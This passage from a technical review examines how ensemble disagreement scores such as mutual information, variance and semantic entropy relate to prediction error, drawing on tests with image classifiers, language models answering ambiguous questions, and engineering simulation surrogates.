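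*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) uses each term of this sum as a disagreement score for one class. The score is meant to correct a weakness of variance, which can't exceed p̄_k(1 − p̄_k) and so stays small for a rare class even when the members disagree strongly about it. The researchers tested the score on retinal photographs in four grades of diabetic eye disease, two of which require treatment. The members were 30 samples from one Bayesian network. The system set aside an image when the score for either grade requiring treatment was high, and the researchers counted how often it classed the remaining cases that required treatment as safe.

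At 80% coverage this miss rate was 30.2%, compared with 33.9% using mutual information and 40.9% using the summed variance of the two treatable grades. Over all levels of coverage, the area under the miss-rate curve was 0.285, about 35% below the 0.436 for mutual information. The reduction at 80% coverage, the more practical setting, was only about 11%. Focusing on the two treatable grades doesn't fully explain the improvement, because mutual information restricted to those grades had an area of 0.452.

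The benefit of the per-class score depended on how the members were made. With dropout, its area was 0.419, against 0.425 for mutual information. A second score, which rises when members that give more probability to a safe grade give less to a treatable one, did much better with dropout, at 0.197. The second score also had the lowest area with a deep ensemble of five, at 0.223, but with the Bayesian network its area was 0.416, which was worse than the per-class score's.

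The per-class score can also be too high. Suppose one member in a hundred is certain of a rare class and the others rule it out completely. That class's exact contribution to the mutual information is 0.046, but the approximation gives 0.495. Toure and Stephens therefore add a check for lopsided predictions like these. By the limit they chose, the approximation was reliable for 82% of images in one treatable grade and 63% in the other, compared with over 94% in the safe grades.

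### Looking only at the top two classes

Disagreement about unlikely classes may not affect the answer. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, propose a score that uses only the two classes with the highest average probabilities, p̄₁ and p̄₂, and the standard deviations of the members' probabilities for them, s₁ and s₂:

R = (p̄₁ − p̄₂) / (s₁ + s₂), and score = 1 − (1 − e^(−R)) p̄₁.

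R compares the leading class's margin with the members' spread. If the average probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and both standard deviations are 0.01, R is 40 and the score is 0.10, the same as one minus the top probability. If both standard deviations are 0.1, R is 4 and the score rises to 0.12. If they are 0.2, the score reaches 0.22. The score penalizes the ensemble's confidence for the members' spread, so it mixes total uncertainty with disagreement. It doesn't distinguish the first two cases in the table, which both score 1.

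The main measured gain is speed. With 100 members and 1,000 classes, computing the score took 0.5 microseconds per input. This was about 320 times faster than average pairwise KL and 1,340 times faster than pairwise Jensen–Shannon, but only about five times faster than mutual information. With five members, all of these scores took around a microsecond or less, which is usually negligible compared with the time needed to run the networks.

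Gillis and colleagues found that the score ranked CIFAR-10 images almost exactly as mutual information did, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for a deep ensemble of five. On CIFAR-100 the correlation fell to 0.77, partly because the new score ignores disagreement about the other 98 classes. They consider this an advantage when the operator only needs to know whether to trust the top answer, but it is a disadvantage when a less likely class is the dangerous one, such as a rare disease that only one member detects.

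## What disagreement proves about error

When a question has exactly one right answer, two members that give different answers can't both be right. Only one group of matching votes can be correct, and it can't be larger than the largest group, so

share of members that are wrong ≥ 1 − largest vote share.

A 3–2 split proves that at least two of the five members are wrong, but it doesn't prove that the majority is wrong. Two members are wrong if the majority is right, three if the minority is right, and all five if neither is right. With a 5–0 vote, either none of the members are wrong or all five are.

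This bound holds however the builder made the members. But the operator usually wants to know whether the majority answer is wrong, and that requires an assumption about how often the members are wrong together. Suppose five members answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right in 70% of 3–2 votes, 93% of 4–1 votes and 99% of 5–0 votes, so the vote split is a good way to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. If the five members were instead copies of one model, every vote would be 5–0 and 30% of the answers would be wrong. Real ensembles fall between these cases, and the operator can't tell where from the votes on a single question.

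### The same bound with squared errors

Members that return probabilities allow a similar bound because, as noted earlier, averaging lowers the Brier score by exactly the variance. If y is the right answer, a member's loss is Σ p_k² − 2p_y + 1. Averaging over the members turns p_y into p̄_y, which also appears in the loss of the averaged prediction. Subtracting one loss from the other removes every term that involves the right answer:

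average member loss − loss of the averaged prediction = average Σ p_k² − Σ p̄_k² = variance.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies deep ensembles to the El Niño climate cycle, gives the full derivation. Since the averaged prediction's loss can't be negative, the members' average loss is at least the variance. The table applies this to five members that each put all their probability on one answer, so a wrong member has a loss of 2.

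| Vote | Who is right | Members wrong | Average member loss | Loss of the averaged prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | The majority | 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 3–2 | The minority | 3 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 3–2 | Nobody | 5 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 0.48 |
| 5–0 | Everybody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–0 | Nobody | 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The variance is the same in all three 3–2 rows, and it proves that the members do badly on average. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) points out that the same disagreement is a risk if the operator will use only one member, but can be useful diversity if the operator combines the members.

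Alamri and colleagues also extend the split between squared bias and variance to predicted probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, let p be a member's probability of "yes", and let t be 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Pick a member at random, draw an answer using its probabilities, and take the squared difference from t. On average this equals

(p̄ − t)² + variance of p + average of p(1 − p).

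Suppose three members give "yes" probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The variance is 0.007 and the last term is 0.153, whatever the right answer is. The first term, the squared bias, is 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no, which makes the total 0.20 or 0.80. With a logarithmic loss, the variance term becomes the mutual information, and the bias is again a distance from the truth.

### Entropy and mutual information with one right answer

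*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) proves what high and low scores imply about a language model's error. It measures the model's epistemic error as KL(p* ‖ p), where p* is the true probabilities of the possible answers and p is the model's. The error is zero when the two match. If there is one right answer, p* gives it a probability of 1, and the error reduces to −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives that answer. The error is 0.51 if the model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, and 3.0 if it gives it 5%.

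When entropy is high, this error must be high too, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't put much of it on the right answer. With two possible answers, an entropy of 0.673 means the more probable one has probability 0.6, so the error is at least 0.51. The guarantee weakens as the number of possible answers grows. With ten, the same entropy allows a probability of 0.87 on the right answer, with the rest spread over the other nine, so the error could be as low as 0.14.

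The result also applies to mutual information, which cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. High mutual information therefore implies high entropy, which implies high epistemic error. But high epistemic error doesn't mean the answer is wrong. An ensemble that gives probability 0.6 to the right answer and 0.4 to another still answers correctly.

Low entropy gives no such certainty. It means that one answer has most of the probability, say at least 0.95. If that answer is right, the epistemic error is at most 0.05, and if it is wrong, the error is at least 3.0. The entropy is the same either way, so Tomov and colleagues bound how often the bad case can occur. Suppose the model's average loss (the average of −ln p_y over all questions) is 0.3, and 80% of its answers have low entropy. Every confident error adds at least 3.0 to the total loss, so at most 10% of all answers can be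 confident errors. That is one in eight of the low-entropy answers, which leaves at least 87.5% of them right. In general,

share of low-entropy answers that are right ≥ 1 − L / (−ln(1 − g) × s),

where L is the average loss, g is the least probability that a low-entropy prediction can give its top answer, and s is the share of answers with low entropy. If only 10% of the answers in the example had low entropy, the bound would fall to zero and guarantee nothing.

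Low mutual information shows that epistemic error is low only under a further condition, because members that all give 0.5/0.5 have zero mutual information but an epistemic error of 0.69. But if the members are accurate on average, they are mostly confident, so mutual information is close to the entropy of the averaged prediction.

High disagreement on a question proves something about error on that question, but low disagreement is reassuring only if the average loss on similar questions is small. Measuring that loss requires an answer key.

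### Questions with several valid answers

Both links depend on the question having one right answer. The tests by Tomov and colleagues include the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. Suppose three members are each certain of a different one, and the true probabilities are a third each. Mutual information is then ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible value for three members. But the averaged prediction also gives each answer a third, so its epistemic error is zero. If only "heat" were correct, the same predictions would have an epistemic error of 1.10.

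Low disagreement is just as ambiguous. If all three members give "heat" 99% and split the remaining 1% evenly, mutual information is zero, yet the epistemic error is 2.44 because the prediction almost rules out two valid answers.

Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula applied to a model's probabilities can determine the model's error. For any prediction, the true probabilities might match it exactly, making the error zero, or might all fall on the answer with the lowest predicted probability, making the error at least ln K for K possible answers. The formula must return the same score in both cases because its only input is the prediction.

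Ambiguity would be harmless if the operator knew how ambiguous each question was. When a question is known to have many equally good answers, a spread-out prediction is a good sign and a concentrated one is a bad sign, the reverse of the usual reading. But a system in use receives both questions with one good answer and questions with many, without labels to distinguish them.

### Testing the scores on ambiguous questions

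To test this on language models, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer probabilities. They started from two collections of questions with several answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, and used a language model to reword each question so that it asked for one answer. They then searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both a keyword from the question and one of the answers, and used another language model to check that each passage stated the fact. Each answer's probability was its share of the confirmed passages. For a question about the fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, giving 35%, 36% and 29%. The resulting sets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

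The ensemble consisted of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, which come from different developers. The researchers compared the ensemble's mutual information with scores computed from one model at a time. Three of these scores use the model's sampled answers or their probabilities. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before computing entropy, SAR weights answers by how similar their meanings are, and the third score is the probability of the most likely answer. Iterative prompting checks whether the model changes its answer after seeing another answer in the prompt. Probes are small models trained to predict the error from the language model's internal activity.

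The measure of success was concordance, the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the higher epistemic error. Guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover the base and instruction-tuned versions of the three models. The questions with one right answer, used for comparison, came from the trivia dataset TriviaQA.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
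| Mutual information of the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| SAR | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

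The ensemble was one of the best methods on TriviaQA but did no better than guessing on MAQA*. TriviaQA differs from the other sets in more than ambiguity, but even within the ambiguous sets, the scores predicted error less well as the entropy of the true answers rose. On the most ambiguous questions, several scores tended to be lower when the error was higher.

Semantic entropy can become a less reliable sign of error as models get larger. From the 1B to the 27B version of Gemma 3, its concordance fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*, although it rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the small model's answers vary because it hasn't learned any of the right ones, so variation still indicates a lack of knowledge, but that a larger model's answers may vary because it has learned several.

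The weakest part of the test is the assumption that Wikipedia counts give the true probabilities. Tomov and colleagues reason that an ideal model would learn the frequencies in its training data, and they use Wikipedia as a substitute for that data. Two other large text collections gave similar probabilities. They concede that nobody has shown language models approach these frequencies as training data grows. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoid having to estimate the probabilities by writing cases from simulated worlds where they are known exactly, though these cases are yes-or-no predictions rather than factual questions.

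A more practical objection is that most users don't care about epistemic error. Someone who asks for one component of the fire triangle and gets "heat" has a correct answer, even if the model would never have said "oxygen". The near-random scores show that disagreement can't be used to tell whether a model has the right spread of answers, but it might still flag invalid ones.

### How much ambiguity hurts flagging

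In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) counted any valid answer as correct. They wrote three versions of each of 539 questions: one with a single right answer, one that asks for any of several right answers, and one too vague to answer without more information. An example of the second kind is "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They tested 16 scores on five models and measured the prediction rejection ratio. This ratio is 0 if withholding the highest-scored answers works no better than withholding answers at random, and 1 if it works perfectly.

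Every score did worse when questions had several valid answers. Performance fell from 0.589 to 0.429 for semantic entropy, and from 0.448 to 0.302 for a count of the different meanings among the sampled answers. The models were about equally accurate on both versions, so harder questions don't explain the drop. The likely cause is that correct answers now vary too. A model that divides its probability equally among N valid answers gives each one 1/N, so its samples disagree even though all of them are right.

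These results are considerably better than guessing. An invalid answer can still come with more disagreement than a valid one, so ambiguity harms flagging less than the near-random concordance on MAQA* might suggest. In practice, ambiguity causes extra false alarms on questions where the model has learned several valid answers.

Vague questions cause the opposite problem, missed errors. The models almost never asked for clarification. They tended to pick one interpretation and answer it consistently, so these answers had lower scores than ordinary wrong answers. Goloburda and colleagues mixed vague questions with clear ones and counted an answer to a vague question as an error unless it asked for clarification. On this mix, semantic entropy's ratio was 0.444. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms on questions with several answers would let through even more of these errors.

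A disagreement score is more useful if the operator can estimate how ambiguous a question is. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that error rates rose steeply with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but only slightly on ambiguous ones. They trained one error predictor for each kind of question, and a third model that estimated a question's ambiguity and weighted the two predictions accordingly. With Qwen3-14B, this raised semantic entropy's rejection ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA, where about 16% of questions are ambiguous.

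The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two defensible answers: 256 levels in total, and 21 before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor using semantic entropy alone estimated a 73.8% chance of error, while a version that adjusted for estimated ambiguity estimated a chance near zero.

It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from recognising ambiguity. The ambiguity model was only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA for Qwen3-14B. Yet replacing its estimates with the true labels gave a smaller gain on AmbigQA, to 0.471. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think a graded estimate is more informative than a yes-or-no label, but the estimate may also carry other information about errors. It added less when they combined all six of their uncertainty scores, raising the AmbigQA result only from 0.555 to 0.571. The method also needs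 graded questions for training, so it loses part of the appeal of disagreement, which can be used without an answer key.

### Conflict or ignorance

Researchers dispute whether mutual information measures what a model doesn't know, even for a question with one right answer. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* sets out axioms that a measure of ignorance should satisfy and shows that mutual information violates some of them.

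One axiom requires the measure, here mutual information, to be highest when the model contains no information. For a yes-or-no question, the paper represents this state with an ensemble whose members' probabilities of "yes" are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its mutual information is 0.28 bits. If half the members instead give "yes" a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0, mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. Yet the second ensemble rules out every probability between 0 and 1, so it seems to contain more information than the first.

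Under another axiom, moving all the members' probabilities by the same amount shouldn't change the measure, because it doesn't spread them out further. But mutual information rises from 0.039 to 0.068 bits when members spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 all move up by 0.3. Variance would satisfy this axiom, but it would still be higher for the two opposed camps than for complete ignorance.

The other half of the entropy split, the members' average entropy, is usually interpreted as noise. In the state of complete ignorance it is 0.72 bits, even though the model has no evidence that the question is noisy. The paper also reports results for models trained on growing shares of two image collections. In three of four cases, the estimated noise started high and fell as training data increased, although the images were no less noisy.

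*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replies that mutual information measures expected information gain, which is how much the model expects to learn about its own parameters from seeing one correct label. This explains the supposedly odd numbers. If half the members are certain of "yes" and half of "no", one label shows which half is right, a gain of one bit. If the members' probabilities of "yes" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, one label only makes some members a little more plausible, a gain of 0.28 bits.

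Ignorance in the everyday sense is closer to how much the prediction would improve with unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that mutual information can also estimate this improvement, but sometimes very badly. In their simple simulations, where they could calculate the right values, mutual information more closely tracked the gain from one more observation. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) generalises the idea by defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty the available experiments can reduce. By that definition, uncertainty caused by a vague question is epistemic if the system can ask the user what they meant.

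Alamri and colleagues derive the disagreement term from the choice of loss and reject the use of axioms to choose a measure. The log loss most heavily penalises errors in the probabilities of very unlikely answers, so mutual information changes when the members' probabilities move towards 0 or 1.

An operator deciding whether to release an answer faces the same risk with either ensemble in the dispute. Both average to 0.5, so if that average is accurate, either answer has an even chance of being wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that only comparison with an outside source of truth can establish whether the average is accurate.

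## Tests on image classifiers and numerical predictors

An ensemble can reduce unflagged mistakes in two ways. Averaging the members' predictions often makes the answers more accurate, so there are fewer mistakes to find, and the predictions may also provide a better score for finding the rest. Disagreement can help only with finding mistakes. A test that doesn't measure the two gains separately can therefore make an improvement from averaging look like a benefit of disagreement.

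### Better answers or better flags

Researchers differ on whether a test should separate gains in accuracy from gains in detecting errors. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, which reflects both, because an operator wants few unflagged mistakes, however the system achieves this. One of their examples is ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates the probability a classifier gives to the correct class. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC for detecting errors than the top probability averaged over dropout passes. But dropout made the classifier more accurate and had a lower (better) area under the risk-coverage curve, at 0.067 against ConfidNet's 0.073.

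In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker use AUROC instead. They point out that an ensemble's higher accuracy can improve its risk-coverage curve even if the ensemble is no better at detecting errors.

For the alternative area that Traub and colleagues propose, a formula shows what each gain contributes:

area = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

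where a is the accuracy. With a perfect ranking, only the last term remains, and it depends on accuracy alone. Suppose accuracy rises from 90.2% to 92.1% while AUROC stays at 0.85. The area falls from 0.0181 to 0.0140, a 22% improvement with no better error detection. At the original accuracy, AUROC would have to rise to about 0.90 to have the same effect.

Those two accuracies come from Bernhardt and colleagues' tests on CT scans of abdominal organs. The scans were one of six collections of medical images on which they compared nine confidence scores. Each of their ensembles averaged three networks and used the averaged top probability as the score.

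| Images | One network | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| Colon tissue | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Kidney cells | 66.3% | 68.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.0% | 74.2% |

The ensembles also made better diagnoses on the other two collections, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. But no method, including the ensembles, was consistently better at finding errors than a single network's top probability, and the result was the same with two other architectures. Error detection was better than chance on every collection, with an AUROC above 0.75. But at a threshold that flagged 20% of the right answers, the scores missed a large share of the errors on most collections.

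Bernhardt and colleagues found that averaging an ensemble's predictions doesn't reliably make the top probability more useful for detecting wrong answers, even when it improves the answers. They didn't test disagreement on its own.

Ensembles had earned much of their reputation by reducing calibration error. Bernhardt and colleagues show why reducing it needn't help to flag wrong answers. They simulated two models that gave the same answers and ranked them in the same order of confidence. One model's confidence was accurate, while the other's was always between 90% and 100%. Their calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting wrong answers.

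### Nineteen methods on the same images

The broadest comparison is *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024). The researchers reimplemented 19 methods of estimating uncertainty, including dropout, deep ensembles of five networks and ensembles with a shared body, and compared them on 13 tasks. One method was too unstable for ImageNet, so they ran it only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they started every other method from the same pretrained network and ran each with five random seeds. When a method gave several predictions for an image, they tried up to 14 ways of combining the predictions into a score and normally reported the one that worked best for the task.

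On ImageNet, most methods detected errors with an AUROC within 0.014 of a single ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10, most were within 0.02, and the best method had an AUROC of 0.95. Recent methods did no better than deep ensembles or dropout.

These figures don't show how well disagreement worked, because they use whichever score worked best for each method. When Mucsányi and colleagues compared the scores separately, mutual information and a related disagreement score were among the worst for detecting a deep ensemble's errors. For a method that adds learned noise inside a single network, disagreement worked as well as total uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend choosing a score by testing it, because what a score is meant to measure was a poor guide to how well it worked.

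Two of the exceptions were evidential methods, EDL and PostNet, which train a single network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities. They detected errors considerably better than the ordinary network, but their answers were less accurate. The advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy. Both methods also did worse than most of the others when the researchers withheld each method's most uncertain answers.

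The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images in each class. On ordinary ImageNet images, it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. But it was the best method for distinguishing clean images from mildly corrupted ones, such as blurred images. It had an advantage there because it was the only method trained on examples of that level of corruption. Deep ensembles and shared-body ensembles did better than it at the next level, and at the two strongest levels it did worse than the ordinary network.

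The methods' performance on CIFAR-10 only weakly predicted their performance on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two was 0.5 or less on nine of the 13 tasks. As ImageNet images were corrupted more heavily, accuracy fell below 25% but the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant, whereas on CIFAR-10 both fell. Even with a constant AUROC, a detector will let through many more mistakes when three-quarters of the answers are wrong.

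### Two scores that rise and fall together

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether splitting predictive entropy into average member entropy and mutual information separates ambiguity from ignorance. The split did not separate them well, because images that scored high on one part tended to score high on the other. Across the 12 methods that allow the split, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

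Some correlation between average entropy and the models' disagreement is inherent in the data. ImageNet contains relatively few training examples of the kinds of pictures people find ambiguous, so the models should also disagree more about them. To estimate this effect, the researchers replaced average entropy with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same pictures. This human disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.45 with the models' disagreement. That figure may be an underestimate, because the human labels are noisy and many pictures tie at zero disagreement. Still, it is far below the 0.78 found with average entropy, and the researchers attribute the gap to the method of splitting the entropy.

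One proposal is to pair estimators of different kinds, such as Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar images and an ordinary network's entropy to detect ambiguous ones. The rank correlation between these two scores was only 0.15, probably because the distance comes from the network's internal representations and the entropy from its final output. Mutual information and average entropy, by contrast, are calculated from the same final outputs. The pairing needs further testing, though, because the distance score worked best on the level of corruption used to train it.

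Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues also used separate sources for the two estimates in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a study of text classifiers. They trained five small heads to identify opinions about food, service, noise and ambiance in restaurant reviews. Variance among the heads measured ignorance, and a separate output learned to predict how often human annotators could not tell what a review implied. With one language model as the base, the predicted ambiguity had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.356 for the best existing method.

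Disagreement among the heads was a weaker signal of error. Its rank correlation with mistakes was 0.287, which by calculation corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68. An ordinary deep ensemble's correlation was 0.201, or an AUROC of about 0.63. Mukherjee and colleagues divided the reviews at the median of each score:

| | Low predicted ambiguity | High predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Low disagreement | 78.8% right | 85.7% right |
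| High disagreement | 56.6% right | 65.3% right |

Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower when disagreement was high, at either level of ambiguity. Accuracy was higher on the more ambiguous reviews, so flagging reviews for ambiguity would have been a poor way to find mistakes. Giving all five heads the same dropout rate, which made them differ less, reduced the correlation between disagreement and errors from 0.287 to 0.198.

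### Why average entropy finds most of the errors

Mutual information adds little when most mistakes occur on pictures that every member is unsure about. Suppose an operator has 1,000 pictures, each showing a pig or a horse, and time to check 100 of them. A two-member ensemble gives the following predictions, and its averaged probabilities are accurate.

| Photographs | Number | Members' probabilities of "pig" | Average entropy | Mutual information | Expected mistakes |
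|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 0.98 and 0.96 | 0.133 | 0.002 | 27 |
| Blurred | 90 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.673 | 0 | 36 |
| Contested | 10 | 0.95 and 0.25 | 0.380 | 0.293 | 4 |

Average entropy and predictive entropy both select the 100 blurred and contested photographs, which contain 40 of the 67 expected mistakes. Mutual information selects the contested photographs first and then clear ones, because the members agree exactly on the blurred ones, so it finds only about seven mistakes. With 90 contested photographs and 10 blurred ones, it would find about 36, while the other two scores would still find 40.

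Real ensemble members rarely agree exactly, so the difference is usually smaller. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores computed from 50 dropout passes on familiar kinds of images. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000. Lower values are better.

| Test images | Averaged top probability | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 52.6 | 54.1 | 53.5 |
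| ImageNet animals and objects | 7.79 | 7.94 | 8.19 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 6.93 | 6.94 | 7.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.23 | 5.49 | 5.71 |
| House numbers | 4.75 | 4.85 | 4.91 |

All three scores use the same averaged answers, so accuracy doesn't explain the differences between them. Mutual information did worse than the averaged top probability on all six sets, and worse than average entropy on five. Jaeger and colleagues had expected mutual information to do better on classes missing from the training data, where the model's ignorance should matter more, but found no reversal. Since dropout members resemble one another more than separately trained networks do, the comparison may understate how well disagreement can detect wrong answers.

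Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used five networks trained separately on 200 ImageNet classes. They tested how well the ensemble could distinguish pictures of those classes from nine collections of other images, including plants and animals, textures, medical images and random noise. Any label the ensemble gives these other images is wrong, so detecting them catches errors, but the test doesn't measure mistakes on pictures of the 200 classes.

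Across the nine collections, average entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.881 and predictive entropy 0.882. The ensemble's mutual information had a mean of 0.835, lower than the 0.860 for a single network's entropy. On the plant and animal photographs, mutual information scored 0.820 and average entropy 0.917.

On the unfamiliar pictures, each member tended to spread its probability over several classes. This limited how confidently the members could disagree, so mutual information was often low. Xia and Bouganis compared familiar and unfamiliar pictures with the same average entropy. Mutual information was about the same for both groups, except that it was slightly higher for textures. Disagreement therefore added little to what the members' own uncertainty already showed about whether a picture was unfamiliar.

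Xia and Bouganis attribute the ensemble's advantage over a single network to averaging five detectors that make different mistakes. If one network is overconfident about an unfamiliar picture, the other four may still give uncertain predictions, which raises the average entropy. The explanation doesn't depend on using entropy. Averaging energy, a score computed from the networks' raw outputs before the softmax, gave a still higher mean AUROC of 0.902.

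Mutual information did best on one collection, ImageNet-O, where predictive entropy had an AUROC of only 0.79. ImageNet-O contains pictures selected because they belong to none of the training classes but an existing network had confidently misclassified them. Xia and Bouganis suggest that such pictures also make the ensemble's members confident in different wrong answers, like the contested photographs in the example. On such pictures, a member's own confidence is misleading, but comparing its answer with the others' is useful.

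The balance between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the amount of training data. When Mucsányi and colleagues trained deep ensembles on 10% of CIFAR-10, mutual information made up about 41% of the average predictive entropy on the test images, compared with about 31% when they used the full training set. Larger networks also tend to disagree less. Results from well-trained classifiers may therefore underestimate how useful disagreement is when data is scarce.

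### Predicting the results of engineering simulations

The spread among several networks is more valuable when they predict only a number, because a single such network gives no warning sign comparable to a classifier's top probability. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested the spread as a warning sign in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, using surrogates, which are networks that quickly approximate slow engineering simulations. An engineer can use the spread to decide which designs need a full simulation.

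In a test on car aerodynamics, five networks trained on 3,252 fastback cars each predicted the air pressure and friction at every point on a car's surface. The test set contained 100 new fastbacks and 100 cars from each of two body styles absent from the training data, notchbacks and estates. The correct values came from a simulation that always gives the same result for the same car, so any difference between a prediction and the simulated result is the network's error.

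The table compares one member with the average of all five. The errors are relative to the simulated values, and drag is calculated from the predicted pressure and friction.

| Body style | Pressure error, one member | Pressure error, ensemble | Drag error, one member | Drag error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastback | 23.1% | 20.8% | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Notchback | 23.5% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
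| Estate | 30.4% | 28.0% | 9.7% | 9.9% |

Averaging reduced the pressure error on every body style but slightly increased the drag error. This is consistent with the rule that averaging lowers the squared error, because the rule compares the ensemble with its average member, and the member in the table may have been unusually good at predicting drag. Errors at different points on the surface can also cancel when the program sums over the surface to calculate drag.

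Tangsali and colleagues tested whether disagreement indicates error by ranking the points on each car in two ways, by how far the members' predictions differed and by the size of the error. Points with more disagreement generally had larger errors. So did points with higher uncertainty estimates from dropout or from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that takes account of distance from the training data. No method was best by every measure, and a method could be good at locating errors without being good at recognising an unfamiliar car.

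The size of the spread is a separate problem from its ranking. If the members share an error, the spread will be too small. Tangsali and colleagues corrected this by using 100 reserved fastbacks with known simulation results to calculate a scaling factor for each predicted quantity:

scaling factor = √(average of error² / spread²).

If the errors at three points are 1, 2 and 3 and the spread at each is 1, the factor is √(14/3), or about 2.2. The program then multiplies later spreads by 2.2 to estimate the likely size of the error. On new fastbacks, the rescaled ranges contained the simulated values about as often as they should. Multiplying every spread by the same factor makes the error estimates more realistic but doesn't change how the points rank. The correction may also be wrong for other body styles. The ensemble's pressure error was about a third higher on estates than on fastbacks,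 so a factor calculated from fastbacks would be too small for estates unless the spread rose by a similar proportion.

The uncertainty in drag depends on whether errors at different points on the surface vary together. Suppose drag were the sum of 100 values, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum would have a standard deviation of 10 if the errors were independent, but 100 if they all rose and fell together. The researchers avoided assuming independence by calculating drag from each of the five ensemble members' complete predictions and measuring the spread of the results, which accounts for errors that vary together.

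## Why ensembles of larger networks disagree less

In most of the tests on image classifiers, disagreement added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty, possibly because retraining the same network produces members that don't differ in informative ways. The members also differ less as networks grow. Lower disagreement scores aren't necessarily worse at identifying wrong answers, though, because every score can fall while the ranking of answers by disagreement stays the same or even improves.

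### Disagreement on shifted images

Training makes the members agree mainly near the training data, so they should disagree more on unfamiliar images. Abe and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five networks, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They compared the original test images with shifted images of the same classes. Some shifted images came from new collections made by repeating the original procedure, some came from a different source of photographs, and some were the original images with added noise, blur or fog.

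The variance among the members was higher on the shifted images, but each member was also less certain about them. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images. The remaining differences were mostly a few percent or too small to distinguish from chance. Measuring disagreement by mutual information instead of variance gave the same result.

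An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose the variance averages 0.01 on images that the members find easy and 0.10 on images that they find hard, whether the images are familiar or shifted. If 10% of the familiar images and 40% of the shifted ones are hard, the average variance is 0.019 on the familiar images and 0.046 on the shifted ones. Disagreement is more than twice as high on the shifted images, but if we already know the members' average uncertainty on an image, knowing their disagreement doesn't help us judge whether the image is shifted.

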